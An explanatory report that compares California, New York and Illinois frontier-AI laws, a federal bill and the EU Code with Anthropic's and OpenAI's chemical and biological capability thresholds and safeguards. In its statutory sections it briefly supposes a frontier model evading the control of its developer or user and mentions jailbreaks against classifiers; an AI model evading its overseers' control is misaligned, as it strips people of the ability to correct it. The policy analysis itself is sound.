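# Legal definitions of AI-enabled weapons harm and developers' chemical and biological capability thresholds

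## What the laws and the company frameworks each set out to do

Three American states, California, New York and Illinois, have passed laws on the most advanced AI models since 2025. Each law defines catastrophe partly by whether a model helped create or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. The companies that build such models had started on the same problem about two years before the first of these laws. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had each published a policy on how much chemical or biological ability in a model calls for stronger safeguards.

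The laws also require the largest developers to publish their own thresholds and to follow the documents that contain them. A company's definition of dangerous capability can therefore have legal effect. It is harder to tell from the text of the laws how far the legal definition constrains the company's.

### Frontier models, thresholds and uplift

The laws apply to frontier models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or elementary steps of arithmetic, according to the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). That total includes both the original training run and later fine-tuning. A foundation model is a general-purpose model trained on a broad data set and adaptable to many tasks. Most of the duties apply to large frontier developers,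 those with more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding year.

Published counts of the models above this line conflict. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* says that no current model meets it. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), from the Washington policy institute CSIS, cites a May 2026 list by the research group Epoch AI that includes three models, xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. That list may well be too short because it rests on outside estimates.

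Computing power measures the size of a training effort and is at best a rough guide to danger. The expert group that advised California on frontier AI in 2025 recommended using it only as a first filter, to pick out developers who may deserve closer attention. A capability threshold is a developer's description of a model ability that calls for stronger safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by an organization that evaluates AI models, found such thresholds in nine of the twelve company policies published by then.

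Developers usually set a threshold by starting with a threat model, which is a plausible path from the AI system to catastrophic harm, and asking what a model would have to be able to do for someone to cause harm that way. Google DeepMind, for instance, defines its thresholds as the minimal set of capabilities that a model would need. The developer then runs capability evaluations, which test whether a model has reached the threshold or is getting close. Testers try to draw out everything the model can do, since a less thorough test would make it look safer than it is. Most policies call for tests before release, and some also call for tests during training and afterward.

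Many of these tests in chemistry and biology try to measure uplift, the ability a person gains from a model beyond what they could do without it. For example, a search engine can lead someone with a little scientific training who wants to make a biological weapon to published information about dangerous pathogens, while a frontier model can pull the information together and guide them through work that once required an expert. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis for a July 2025 hearing, draws this contrast. The uplift is the difference between the two results, so a model that only repeats what the search engine found provides little, even if the subject is alarming. Developers can estimate uplift with a trial in which some novices work with the model and others work without it. METR reports that Anthropic used such trials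 on Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

### From voluntary policies to statutes

Anthropic (2023) put the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) into effect on September 19, 2023. OpenAI published a beta version of its Preparedness Framework that December. Both policies were voluntary. In May 2024, at the AI Seoul Summit, sixteen companies agreed to publish protocols of this kind, and four more joined later.

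In August 2024 California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, by Senator Scott Wiener. According to Gluck (2024), in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*, it aimed to keep powerful models from producing "critical harms", including cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm, and required them to be able to shut a model down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that the debate was about whether regulation should depend on the cost and computation behind a model or on "the system's actual risks". He thought that focusing on the largest models could give the public false comfort, because smaller, specialized ones might be equally dangerous. He nevertheless agreed that California needed safety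 protocols, and later commissioned the expert group, which reported in June 2025 and focused its advice on transparency.

In July 2025, the European Union published its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary document that sets out how developers can meet their duties under the EU AI Act. Developers who sign it must define measurable tiers for each systemic risk based on model capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. California enacted SB 53, also Wiener's bill, on September 29, 2025, a year after the veto, and it took effect in January 2026. SB 53 requires large developers to report serious incidents and to publish and follow a frontier AI framework that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, but it does not ban the release of dangerous models.

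New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and the governor signed it that December after negotiating changes with lawmakers. The governor signed the resulting amendment on March 27, 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment repealed the original article and replaced it with one that repeats SB 53's central definitions almost word for word, as the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* shows.

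Illinois followed with SB 315, which its governor signed on July 6, 2026. It takes effect on the same day as New York's law. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) identifies it as the first state law to require independent safety audits of frontier models. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the wording of its catastrophic risk definition "virtually identical" to that of the other two states.

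### Risk of an outcome and capability of a model

These three laws define a catastrophic risk as the risk that a developer's work on a frontier model will contribute to deaths, injuries or property damage above a set amount. A company threshold instead describes something the model is able to do, such as giving a novice meaningful help toward a known weapon, regardless of whether anyone will ever use it that way.

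Suppose a developer tests a new model before release and finds that it could help a novice get most of the way to making a biological weapon. The tests are enough to show that the model has crossed the company's threshold, but not that it poses a catastrophic risk in the legal sense. That also depends on how well the safeguards hold, who gets access, whether an attacker could carry out the physical work, and how many people an attack would hurt. Good safeguards can make the risk small without changing what the model is capable of. Conversely, a model that falls just short of the threshold may still add to the risk if its developer releases it to millions of people with no safeguards.

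Capabilities and risk also require different evidence. A developer can test a capability in advance, using volunteers and expert graders to produce a score. Estimating risk requires judgments about rare events and hostile people, with very little history to calibrate them. This gives companies a practical reason to write their policies around capabilities, even though they are worried about harm.

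Developers derive their capability thresholds from threat models, so a capability serves as a stand-in for a risk that they cannot measure directly. SB 53 relies on the same connection between capability and risk. It defines catastrophic risk but leaves the thresholds to developers, who must describe the ones they use to judge whether a model has "capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk".

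California's lawmakers nearly gave capability its own definition in the law. The July 2025 draft defined a "dangerous capability" as a model's capacity to do one of four things, including giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon. Wiener also accepted amendments, set out that month by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, that would have required a developer to tell the state's attorney general the first time a model reached one of the company's own thresholds. Neither provision became law. The committee's September analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), records that the separate term was merged into the definition of catastrophic risk, and the enacted list of reportable incidents does not include reaching a threshold. The analysis lists the merger among changes made to meet opponents' concerns, so the merger looks more like a concession than a settled view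 about how to define danger.

### Incorporation, divergence and delegation

There are three ways to read the relation between the statutes and the company thresholds. Lawmakers may have written the industry's tests into law (incorporation), set a different standard (divergence), or let each company's thresholds define what compliance requires (delegation). Each law contains both a definition and a set of duties, so one reading may fit the definition and another the duties.

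If the statute and the company policies covered the same kind of user, the same amount of help and the same weapons, that would support the view that the law incorporated the companies' tests. Records showing that legislators had those tests in front of them as they drafted would be stronger evidence, and some such records exist. The July analysis cited two company documents in arguing for adding thresholds to SB 53. One was an OpenAI report from April 2025, which warned that the company's models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. SB 53's findings call the publication of frontier AI frameworks an industry best practice, and New York's findings repeat the phrase. Brookings concludes that much of the law codifies what major companies already claim to do.

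All of this evidence concerns the practice of having and publishing thresholds. A legislature can require that practice without adopting any company's test, so the evidence does not settle whether the laws adopted the companies' tests. Similar wording would not settle it either, since two texts may agree because they share a source. CSIS finds that the bills that passed were the modest ones that mirrored industry practice, but it attributes the resemblance to governments and companies having developed their ideas together, often with the same people involved. For example, the Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani was a vice chair of one of the EU Code's working groups and coauthored the expert report that shaped SB 53.

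Strong evidence of divergence would be a model that crosses a company's threshold but poses no catastrophic risk under the statute, or one that poses such a risk but crosses no threshold. Different wording is weak evidence by itself, because two phrases can classify the same models in the same way. A difference matters more if it changes what a developer has to do. Mismatches between the definitions could occur, because Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as METR summarizes it, tracks biological and chemical threats, while the state laws also name radiological and nuclear weapons.

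The case for delegation would be strong if the laws set no minimum for a threshold, gave no official the power to reject a lax one, and punished a company for breaking its own rules. The committee's September analysis supports this case by describing SB 53 as prescribing no particular standards for what developers disclose. New York's penalty clause also supports it, because it allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, and $3 million for each later one, when a large developer fails to comply with its own framework. A court decision that a company's thresholds must track the statutory definition of catastrophic risk would count heavily against delegation, as would rules about the thresholds themselves, like those in the EU Code.

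Incorporation and delegation can look alike until a company rewrites a threshold. If the statute had incorporated the industry's test, the legal standard would stay the same, whereas under delegation it would change with the company's threshold. Such revisions are routine. Anthropic had issued eight versions of its RSP by May 26, 2026, and the eighth revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

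## What counts as weapons harm under the statutes

SB 53 covers weapons harm within its definition of catastrophic risk and does not define it separately. Help with a weapon is one of three ways that risk can arise. The definition is in section 22757.11(c) of California's Business and Professions Code and is followed by three exclusions.

The definition requires a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things. Under the weapons clause, the model provides "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon. Under the other two, it commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or it evades the control of its developer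 or user.

The codified section, which the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces, does not define many of its most important terms, including "materially contribute", "serious injury", "single incident", "expert-level assistance" and "weapon". It does define property, as "tangible or intangible property", and sets criteria for what counts as a frontier model, a developer of one, and deployment.

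### The elements of the definition

Because the definition concerns risk, it can apply before anyone is harmed. The risk must be foreseeable, so developers are presumably not responsible for dangers that nobody could have anticipated. It must also be material, which rules out trivial risks, but SB 53 sets no probability threshold and does not specify whether a smaller chance can be material when the possible harm is larger. A regulator and a company's lawyers could therefore disagree about whether a one-in-a-thousand chance of an attack that kills thousands is material.

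A developer can contribute to the harm by developing, storing, using or deploying the model. In the text that AGORA reproduces, deployment means making the model available to a third party, except when the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. Because the definition also covers development, storage and use, it includes models that are never released to the public. A company that only stores a dangerous model can therefore pose a catastrophic risk, for example because thieves might copy its weights, the numerical parameters that training adjusts.

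Under California's SB 53, a developer's work must "materially contribute" to the harm, which is a looser standard than causing it. *California's SB 53*, an explainer from the Future of Privacy Forum, a data policy think tank, contrasts this with the RAISE Act as New York's legislature first passed it. That version required the developer's actions to be a "substantial factor" in the harm, and the harm to be a "probable consequence" of them. California's law has neither requirement, but a court would still have to decide which contributions are material. For example, it might be unclear whether a model contributed materially if it saved a skilled group two weeks of work but the group would have succeeded anyway.

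Deaths and serious injuries count together and must total more than 50, so 10 deaths and 41 serious injuries would be enough. "Serious injury" is harder to apply to a chemical or biological attack than to an explosion. Many people might fall ill and recover within a week, or learn they were exposed and never develop symptoms. The statute gives no test for which of them to count.

An attack need only meet either the property figure or the casualty figure, so one that injured nobody could qualify if it contaminated enough buildings. Since California's statute includes intangible property, a fall in a company's share price after an attack might count too. Lost wages and evacuation costs are harder to classify as property damage.

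Under the single-incident requirement, a regulator cannot add up harms from separate incidents. Three attacks by different people, each injuring 20, would not meet the threshold even if the same model had helped all three attackers. An outbreak is harder to classify, because it can spread from one release for months and across several countries. Treating it as one incident seems the better reading, since every case comes from the same act, but the text does not require it.

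"Expert-level assistance" most naturally means help at least as good as an expert could give, regardless of who receives it. This differs from uplift, which depends on how much the recipient gains. The phrase could also mean help advanced enough to be useful to an expert.

The help must go toward creating or releasing the weapon. Help with buying or stealing a finished weapon does not clearly count as either. The model does not have to help with the whole project. Expert-level help at one step may be enough if it creates a material risk of a large enough harm.

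SB 53 lists four kinds of weapon but does not set a test for what makes something a weapon or adopt one from criminal law. Toxic industrial chemicals and radioactive medical sources have ordinary uses, and presumably become weapons only when someone intends to hurt people with them. On that reading, an accidental release from a legitimate laboratory falls outside the weapons clause, regardless of how many people it hurts or how much a model helped the researchers.

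### Harm through a listed route

A risk must satisfy all of these elements. The harm must arise from an incident "involving a frontier model doing any of the following", so the list that follows describes the incident that produces the harm. Because of the word "any", one of the three routes is enough, but the harm is still required.

The Future of Privacy Forum's explainer instead lists the deaths or property damage and the three routes as four separate things a frontier model could do. On that version, a model would pose a catastrophic risk by giving expert-level help with a weapon, even one that could hurt only a few people, or by contributing to 51 deaths in any way, such as through faulty medical advice. SB 53 covers neither case. The law firm Skadden's summary, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), correctly treats the routes as limits on what counts as a catastrophic risk.

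SB 53's list of critical safety incidents, which developers must report to the state, supports the same reading. The list has separate entries for harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized and for loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury. If a catastrophic risk requires both a route and a large harm, the loss-of-control entry clearly serves to cover cases that hurt fewer than 51 people. If evading control were a catastrophic risk by itself, the catastrophic-risk entry would already cover any harm that followed, and the loss-of-control entry would add almost nothing.

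The list has no matching entry for smaller weapons attacks. If a model gave expert-level help with a chemical weapon and the attack killed ten people, the text would support two opposing arguments. The developer could argue that no catastrophic risk had materialized, because the harm never reached the statutory amount. The state could answer that the attack might easily have killed many more, and that the risk materialized when the attack took place.

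The mistaken reading would also distort comparisons with industry practice, because it would make the weapons clause seem very similar to a company's capability threshold.

### The three exclusions

The most important exclusion for weapons concerns public information. A risk does not count if it comes from information that a model outputs and that is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. Without the condition about the source, once one chatbot had given out a dangerous piece of information, every other developer could call it public.

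How much the exclusion removes depends on what "substantially similar form" means. Suppose a model collects the facts a user needs from forty published papers, resolves the contradictions and puts the facts in order, producing an answer that resembles no public document. A developer could argue that the exclusion still applies because the facts are public, but then the word "form" would be unnecessary. Under a very strict reading, almost any fresh summary would differ in form from its sources, and the exclusion would cover little more than copying. A sensible middle position would be to ask whether someone with the public version would have about as much work left to do as someone with the model's answer.

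The exclusion applies only to information, but much of what people want from an expert is advice about their own situation. For example, a model might diagnose why a user's attempt failed. That diagnosis probably isn't published anywhere, even if the principles behind it are in textbooks. A developer could therefore show that all of a model's general answers are public and still have to account for the model's troubleshooting.

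The definition also leaves a gap when someone posts a model's output on a website, because the website is not a foundation model but the text came from one. If the website counts as the source, each leak of dangerous output would narrow the definition slightly. Treating the model as the source would prevent this, but a developer might then have to find out whether a person or a model wrote a page before relying on it.

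SB 53 also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, so a federal laboratory's authorized defensive research with a frontier model would not create a catastrophic risk under the statute. State and foreign governments have no equivalent exclusion, and the text does not specify how far the federal exclusion extends to private contractors.

The remaining exclusion covers harm that a frontier model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to it. The main definition already requires a material contribution, but it applies that test to the developer's work, while the exclusion applies it to the model. The exclusion may reassure companies whose models run inside other firms' products. For example, it would apply if a frontier model only tidied up the text that a specialized biology program produced, and the dangerous help came from the biology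 program.

The biology program might well fall outside SB 53 too, however dangerous it was, because the statute defines a frontier model as general-purpose and very large. California's legislature acknowledged part of this gap by finding that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future.

Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. The law schedules no review of the definition of catastrophic risk, which contains the casualty figure and the weapons clause.

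### Other versions of the definition

New York and Illinois have enacted versions of the weapons clause, and a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, contains another. The EU's Code of Practice describes CBRN risk differently.

| Text | Minimum harm | Link between the model and the weapon | Weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage | Expert-level assistance in creation or release | CBRN |
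| RAISE Act as first passed (New York) | Death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damages | Causing or materially enabling the harm through creation or use | CBRN |
| RAISE Act as amended (New York) | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | CBRN |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | CBRN |
| FRONTIER Act (federal bill) | Same as SB 53, but property excludes lost equity value | Assistance that is not publicly available, in development or release | CBRN and cyber |
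| EU Code of Practice | None | Lowering barriers or increasing impact | CBRN |

As first passed, the RAISE Act used the term "critical harm". The bill text from the New York State Senate set the casualty figure at 100 or more people, about twice California's, and counted damage to "rights in money or property", which is broader than damage to property alone. The weapons provision covered the "creation or use" of a CBRN weapon. It required that the developer's use, storage or release of a model caused or materially enabled the harm, but set no minimum quality of help. "Use" is also broader than "release", a word that suits a gas or a pathogen better than a nuclear explosive.

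That definition could block a release, because the original act prohibited developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm (TechRepublic, *New York's RAISE Act*, 2025). Legislators therefore had good reason to keep it narrow. California's definition mainly determines what a developer must assess and disclose, so its breadth burdens companies less.

The March 2026 amendment to New York's law replaced "critical harm" with "catastrophic risk". New York State Senate's *Section 1420*, the amended code, uses California's risk test and sets the threshold at "more than fifty people". Under the definition in IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, weapons harm now qualifies only if it involves expert-level assistance. Some guides were not updated promptly, and Skadden still attributed a 100-person threshold to New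 York in July 2026.

Since the amendment, an attack that injures 60 people meets the casualty threshold, but a model whose help falls below expert level no longer qualifies through the weapons route, even if that help was essential to the attack.

Illinois copied California more directly. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315, as enacted) has the same figures, routes and exclusions, and leaves the same terms undefined. A ruling in one state on the meaning of "expert-level" would be a natural guide for courts in the other two, though it would not bind them. Illinois makes the definition easier to revisit, because its emergency management agency must report every year from 2029 and can recommend changes to any part of the act.

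The federal bill departs further from California's wording. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026, with five cosponsors from both parties. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the bill aims partly to avoid a patchwork of state rules. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) still requires a large harm through a listed route and keeps all three exclusions, but in the weapons route it replaces expert-level assistance with "assistance that is not publicly available".

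SB 53 compares a model's help with what an expert could provide, while the federal bill compares it with what people can already get. A developer would therefore have to find out different things about a model under each. Under the bill, modest help could count if nobody else offered it, and excellent help might not count if anyone could obtain it.

The new phrase is also hard to reconcile with the exclusion for public information, which the bill retains. The exclusion disregards what other foundation models provide, but the phrase in the weapons route has no such limit. If several chatbots give the same help to anyone with an account, that help is arguably publicly available, and none of their developers would fall within the route. A court could avoid this result by reading the exclusion's limit into the weapons route, but courts often presume that a legislature means something different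 when it uses different words in neighboring provisions.

The federal bill replaces "creation" with "development", which may cover earlier work, such as designing a weapon that nobody has built. It also adds cyber weapons, which it does not define. SB 53 covers a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so it does not cover a criminal who gets a model's help with destructive code and then directs the attack personally. The federal bill would cover that help if the help was not publicly available and the attack could do enough damage. The bill's definition of property excludes "the loss of value of equity", so a fall in share price would not count as property damage, as it arguably could under California's wording.

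None of this was law by mid-September 2026. As of September 9, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed only the bill's introduction and its referral to two House committees. In late August, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that one cosponsor, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, was pushing for a September markup, when a committee amends a bill and votes on it. On September 17, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor.

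Under the EU Code, a model adds to CBRN risk if it lowers the barriers to an attack or increases the attack's impact. This is closer to how companies think about uplift than any of the American definitions are. The Code's description sets no casualty figure, so a model that made small attacks much easier could fit it and still fall outside all three state laws. But the description doesn't specify how far a barrier must fall before the risk becomes unacceptable, which depends on each developer's own risk tiers.

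## The chemical and biological thresholds developers have set

Anthropic and OpenAI have each set two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower thresholds concern people with some scientific training and weapons that already exist. The upper thresholds concern more capable groups and mostly new weapons. The state laws don't distinguish by how capable the people are or by whether the weapon is new.

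Small changes in a threshold's wording can matter a great deal. Anthropic has worded its upper threshold in three quite different ways since March 2025. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise the policy containing both its thresholds.

### Anthropic's CBRN thresholds in 2025

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels, and a label such as ASL-3 could mean either a kind of model or the protections around it. In version 2.0, released in October 2024, ASL-3 meant only a set of protections, which the company could attach to some capability thresholds and not to others.

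Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was in force when the company first activated ASL-3 in May 2025. A model reached CBRN-3, the lower of the policy's two CBRN thresholds, if it could "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate degree in a scientific or technical subject, create or obtain a CBRN weapon and deploy it. An appendix added that these people would have funding and up to a year to work, but no specialized expertise at the start.

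The policy defined CBRN-3 twice. The summary referred to creating or obtaining a weapon "and" deploying it, while the appendix referred to obtaining, producing "or" deploying one. A model that could help someone make a weapon but not deploy it would meet only the appendix's definition. Anthropic presented the appendix as the full definition, so the broader version presumably governed.

Neither version would have let an outsider classify a borderline model. In a footnote, Anthropic said it was uncertain how to choose a specific threshold. It kept a confidential list of the CBRN capabilities that would lead it to strengthen its safeguards, and planned to share the list with government AI safety institutes and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. The secrecy makes sense because a detailed list would also be useful to an attacker, but it means that the public text contained only part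 of the test.

Anthropic added the upper threshold, CBRN-4, in March 2025. It covered models that could substantially uplift the weapons programs of moderately resourced states with expert teams, for example by designing novel weapons, speeding up existing work or sharply reducing the technical barriers. The appendix gave a more concrete working definition, under which the model would let a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists come close to matching a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team. That definition covered only biology, although the threshold applied to all four kinds of weapon.

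### The protections behind ASL-3

A model that crossed CBRN-3 had to meet both a deployment standard to prevent misuse and a security standard to prevent theft of the model's weights. To meet the deployment standard, Anthropic had to show through adversarial testing that realistic attackers were very unlikely to consistently get dangerous help. An occasional jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards) did not by itself violate the standard if the company found and fixed it quickly enough.

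In October 2024, Anthropic outlined four layers of protection: matching access to the type of customer, screening prompts and answers in real time with separate classifier models, analyzing conversations more slowly afterward, and responding quickly to new jailbreaks. The deployment standard also allowed vetted, trusted users to work with weaker filters if other controls took their place. Legitimate biologists need an exemption like this because a filter that blocks a question about weapons may also block one about vaccines.

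The security standard covered theft by criminals, terrorist groups, corporate spies and ordinary insiders. It did not cover states that specifically target the company, or roughly ten non-state groups with the resources of a state. In version 2.2, Anthropic also excluded sophisticated insiders. It explained that the danger behind CBRN-3 came from many people using an unguarded model, and that a widely shared jailbreak was more likely to cause this than a theft.

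That explanation shows how much the safeguards depend on whom the developer has in mind when setting a threshold. A company concerned that thousands of people with science degrees might gain a dangerous ability should concentrate on what the public can get from its product. Theft matters much more if the concern is a few well-funded teams, because one stolen copy would be enough for them.

If Anthropic could not meet the ASL-3 standards, version 2.2 allowed it to use temporary measures that gave the same level of assurance. Otherwise, the company committed to replacing the model with a less capable one or, if the problem was security, deleting the weights. It also committed to pausing training of any comparable or stronger model until the security standard was in place.

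For CBRN-4, Anthropic expected to require ASL-4, whose security standard would protect against theft by states. It promised to describe ASL-4 in a later update. Version 2.2 was the last version before Anthropic completely rewrote the policy. The rewritten policy stopped listing specific controls for future levels because, Anthropic said, such lists were too rigid.

### The split between non-novel and novel weapons

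Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective February 24, replaced the CBRN thresholds with one for non-novel chemical and biological weapons and another for novel ones. Anthropic calls them CB-1 and CB-2.

CB-1 describes the same actor as CBRN-3 and keeps most of its wording, but it drops radiological and nuclear weapons and adds that the weapons must have "serious potential for catastrophic damages". A model that could help a chemistry graduate make a crude weapon able to injure a handful of people would have met the wording of CBRN-3, but it would not meet CB-1. The added condition moved the threshold closer to the statutes, which also require a large harm, although Anthropic set no figure.

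The new version also has no appendix of detailed definitions, so the lower threshold no longer includes the year of effort, the funding, or the broader wording with "or". Under CB-1 as written, a model has to help with both getting a weapon and deploying it.

In version 3.0, CB-2 covered models that could significantly help threat actors create or obtain a weapon and deploy it. Anthropic's example of such actors was "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", which need not belong to a state. The potential damage had to be far greater than that of past catastrophes such as COVID-19.

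Version 3.0 changed the consequences of crossing a threshold even more than it changed its wording. Earlier versions committed Anthropic not to train or deploy a dangerous model without adequate safeguards. The new policy has one column for what the company plans to do and another for what it thinks the industry should do. Anthropic wrote that it could not commit to following the industry recommendations on its own.

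For CB-1, the practical difference is modest. Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, with classifiers at least as robust as the first ones it deployed. It expects to meet the recommendation it makes for the industry, but doesn't guarantee this because attackers keep adapting.

The difference is much larger for CB-2. The industry recommendation is that even well-resourced attackers should be unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably or do catastrophic harm with stolen weights. Anthropic thinks this would probably require security near the fourth of five levels defined by RAND, a research institute. Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses, and to advise policymakers on detecting the most concerning threats early. In 2025 the company expected its upper threshold to require security against states, but the minimum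 it now promises was designed for the lower threshold.

Anthropic's reason was a collective action problem. If one developer paused to build safeguards and the others did not, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The company acknowledged that this had not happened yet. Version 2.2 had already allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. The new version gives Anthropic that freedom in advance, without any finding about a particular rival, so the policy now depends more on the argument about competition.

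Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective July 8, still contains some promises to delay development, for example if Anthropic has a clear lead or if all its competitors have strong safety measures. Those promises concern "highly capable" models, a term the company ties to the automation of AI research, so a model that crossed only CB-2 would not trigger them.

### The rewrite of the novel threshold

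Anthropic rewrote CB-2 in version 3.3, three months after the split. The threshold now covers models that can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is the main barrier to developing novel weapons with catastrophic potential. A model meets the threshold if a well-resourced team could use it to go from designing an agent through to deploying it, when the team would otherwise have needed to recruit one of the few world-leading specialists.

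Footnotes explain most of the terms. A well-resourced team might have millions of dollars and support from people with recent PhDs from top programs. The small number of specialists might be in the hundreds. "Otherwise" refers to a world with only the best AI models of 2023. The potential harm must be at least comparable to that of COVID-19. Version 3.4 made five changes to the policy, none of them to the chemical and biological thresholds.

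| Version of Anthropic's upper threshold | Who gets the help | What the model contributes | Scale of potential harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 (May 2025) | Moderately resourced state programs with expert teams | Substantial uplift, such as novel design, faster work or lower technical barriers | Not stated |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | Threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing | Significant help with creating or obtaining a weapon and deploying it | Far beyond COVID-19 |
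| 3.3 (May 2026) | A well-resourced team | A substitute for a world-leading specialist, from design to deployment | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

Anthropic gave only one reason for the rewrite, "to better track the threat model of concern", and did not explain what was wrong with the February wording. One plausible problem is that any model good enough to speed up ordinary scientific work would "significantly help" a team that already has experts, so the threshold would measure little that is specific to weapons. Asking whether the model removes the main bottleneck avoids this problem.

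The rewrite nevertheless seems to have made the threshold harder to meet. Suppose a model halves the time an expert team needs to develop a new weapon, but leaves a few problems that only a leading specialist could solve. That is significant help, so the model could meet the February threshold if the weapon were destructive enough. It would not meet the May threshold, because it doesn't replace the specialist.

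The change in severity works in the opposite direction. A model that could replace the specialist for a weapon about as harmful as COVID-19 would meet the May wording but not the February one. This change probably matters less in practice, because developers test how much a model helps but have no comparable way to measure how many people an unbuilt weapon would kill. Models also tend to become useful assistants well before they can replace the best people in a field. The stricter requirement for help is therefore likely to determine when a model crosses the threshold.

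The rewrite looks like a smaller change when compared with the 2025 threshold, CBRN-4. The old working definition of CBRN-4 also described recent PhDs reaching a level that normally takes the best people in the world, and the May wording partly returns to that idea. But a model could also meet CBRN-4 by substantially accelerating existing work, and the current text has no equivalent criterion.

Two parts of the current wording are open to dispute. First, it assumes that scarce expertise is the main barrier to novel weapons. If materials or equipment were the harder part, a model could replace the specialist and the team would still fail, and it is unclear whether such a model would have crossed the threshold. Second, "end-to-end" could suggest that the model must contribute at every stage. The better reading is that the team must be able to complete every stage with the model's help, so a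 stage the team can already handle alone should not keep the model below the threshold.

Anthropic left its planned safeguards for CB-2 as they were in February, so the rewrite affects only when those safeguards apply.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

The December 2023 beta of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework graded each risk as low (not yet a significant problem), medium, high or critical (the maximum level of concern). CBRN threats were one of four categories, along with cybersecurity, persuasion and model autonomy. In the CBRN category, the medium level covered helping existing experts create known threats. The high level covered enabling people with basic training to create a threat, or an expert to develop a novel one.

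Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated April 15, 2025, has only two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI removed the lower two because they played no operational part in its work. That is a fair reason for a document about when to act, since reaching Medium did not stop a release. The four-level scale was useful, though, because it showed how close a model was to the level that would require OpenAI to act.

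Under version 2, a model reaches High in biology and chemistry if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. Counterfactual assistance is OpenAI's term for uplift, which it judges against the tools available in 2021. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. The danger is that terrorist attacks with known kinds of weapon would become more likely and frequent.

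OpenAI's threshold is close to Anthropic's CB-1, but it requires that the help enable a novice to succeed, whereas CB-1 requires only that the help be significant. CB-1 also requires help with deploying the weapon, while OpenAI's threshold covers only creating the threat. A model could in principle cross either threshold without crossing the other. OpenAI's tests cover more than its threshold does, including the release of a biological threat.

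A 2025 critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, pointed out that OpenAI's High threshold does not specify how many novices a model has to enable, so it could be 0.01 percent of them or all of them. Among a million people with basic training in biology, 0.01 percent is a hundred people. That might be enough to worry about, but a trial with a few dozen volunteers would almost certainly miss an effect that rare. Anthropic's lower threshold does not specify a number either.

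The critique also treated chemical and biological misuse as relatively low-stakes when a company can withdraw its model, because small incidents would probably come first and serve as a warning. This argument is more persuasive for chemical weapons than for contagious diseases, where the first successful attack could be very large. It also fits poorly with OpenAI's reasons for tracking biology, since the company tracks only severe harms that people would feel immediately or could not feasibly remedy.

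OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds nominally cover chemistry and biology equally. In a footnote, however, OpenAI wrote that it would prioritize biological tests, since biological threats could be more severe, and use the results as indicators for the whole category. It still promised safeguards against both. This testing approach might miss a model that is unusually good at chemistry but mediocre at biology.

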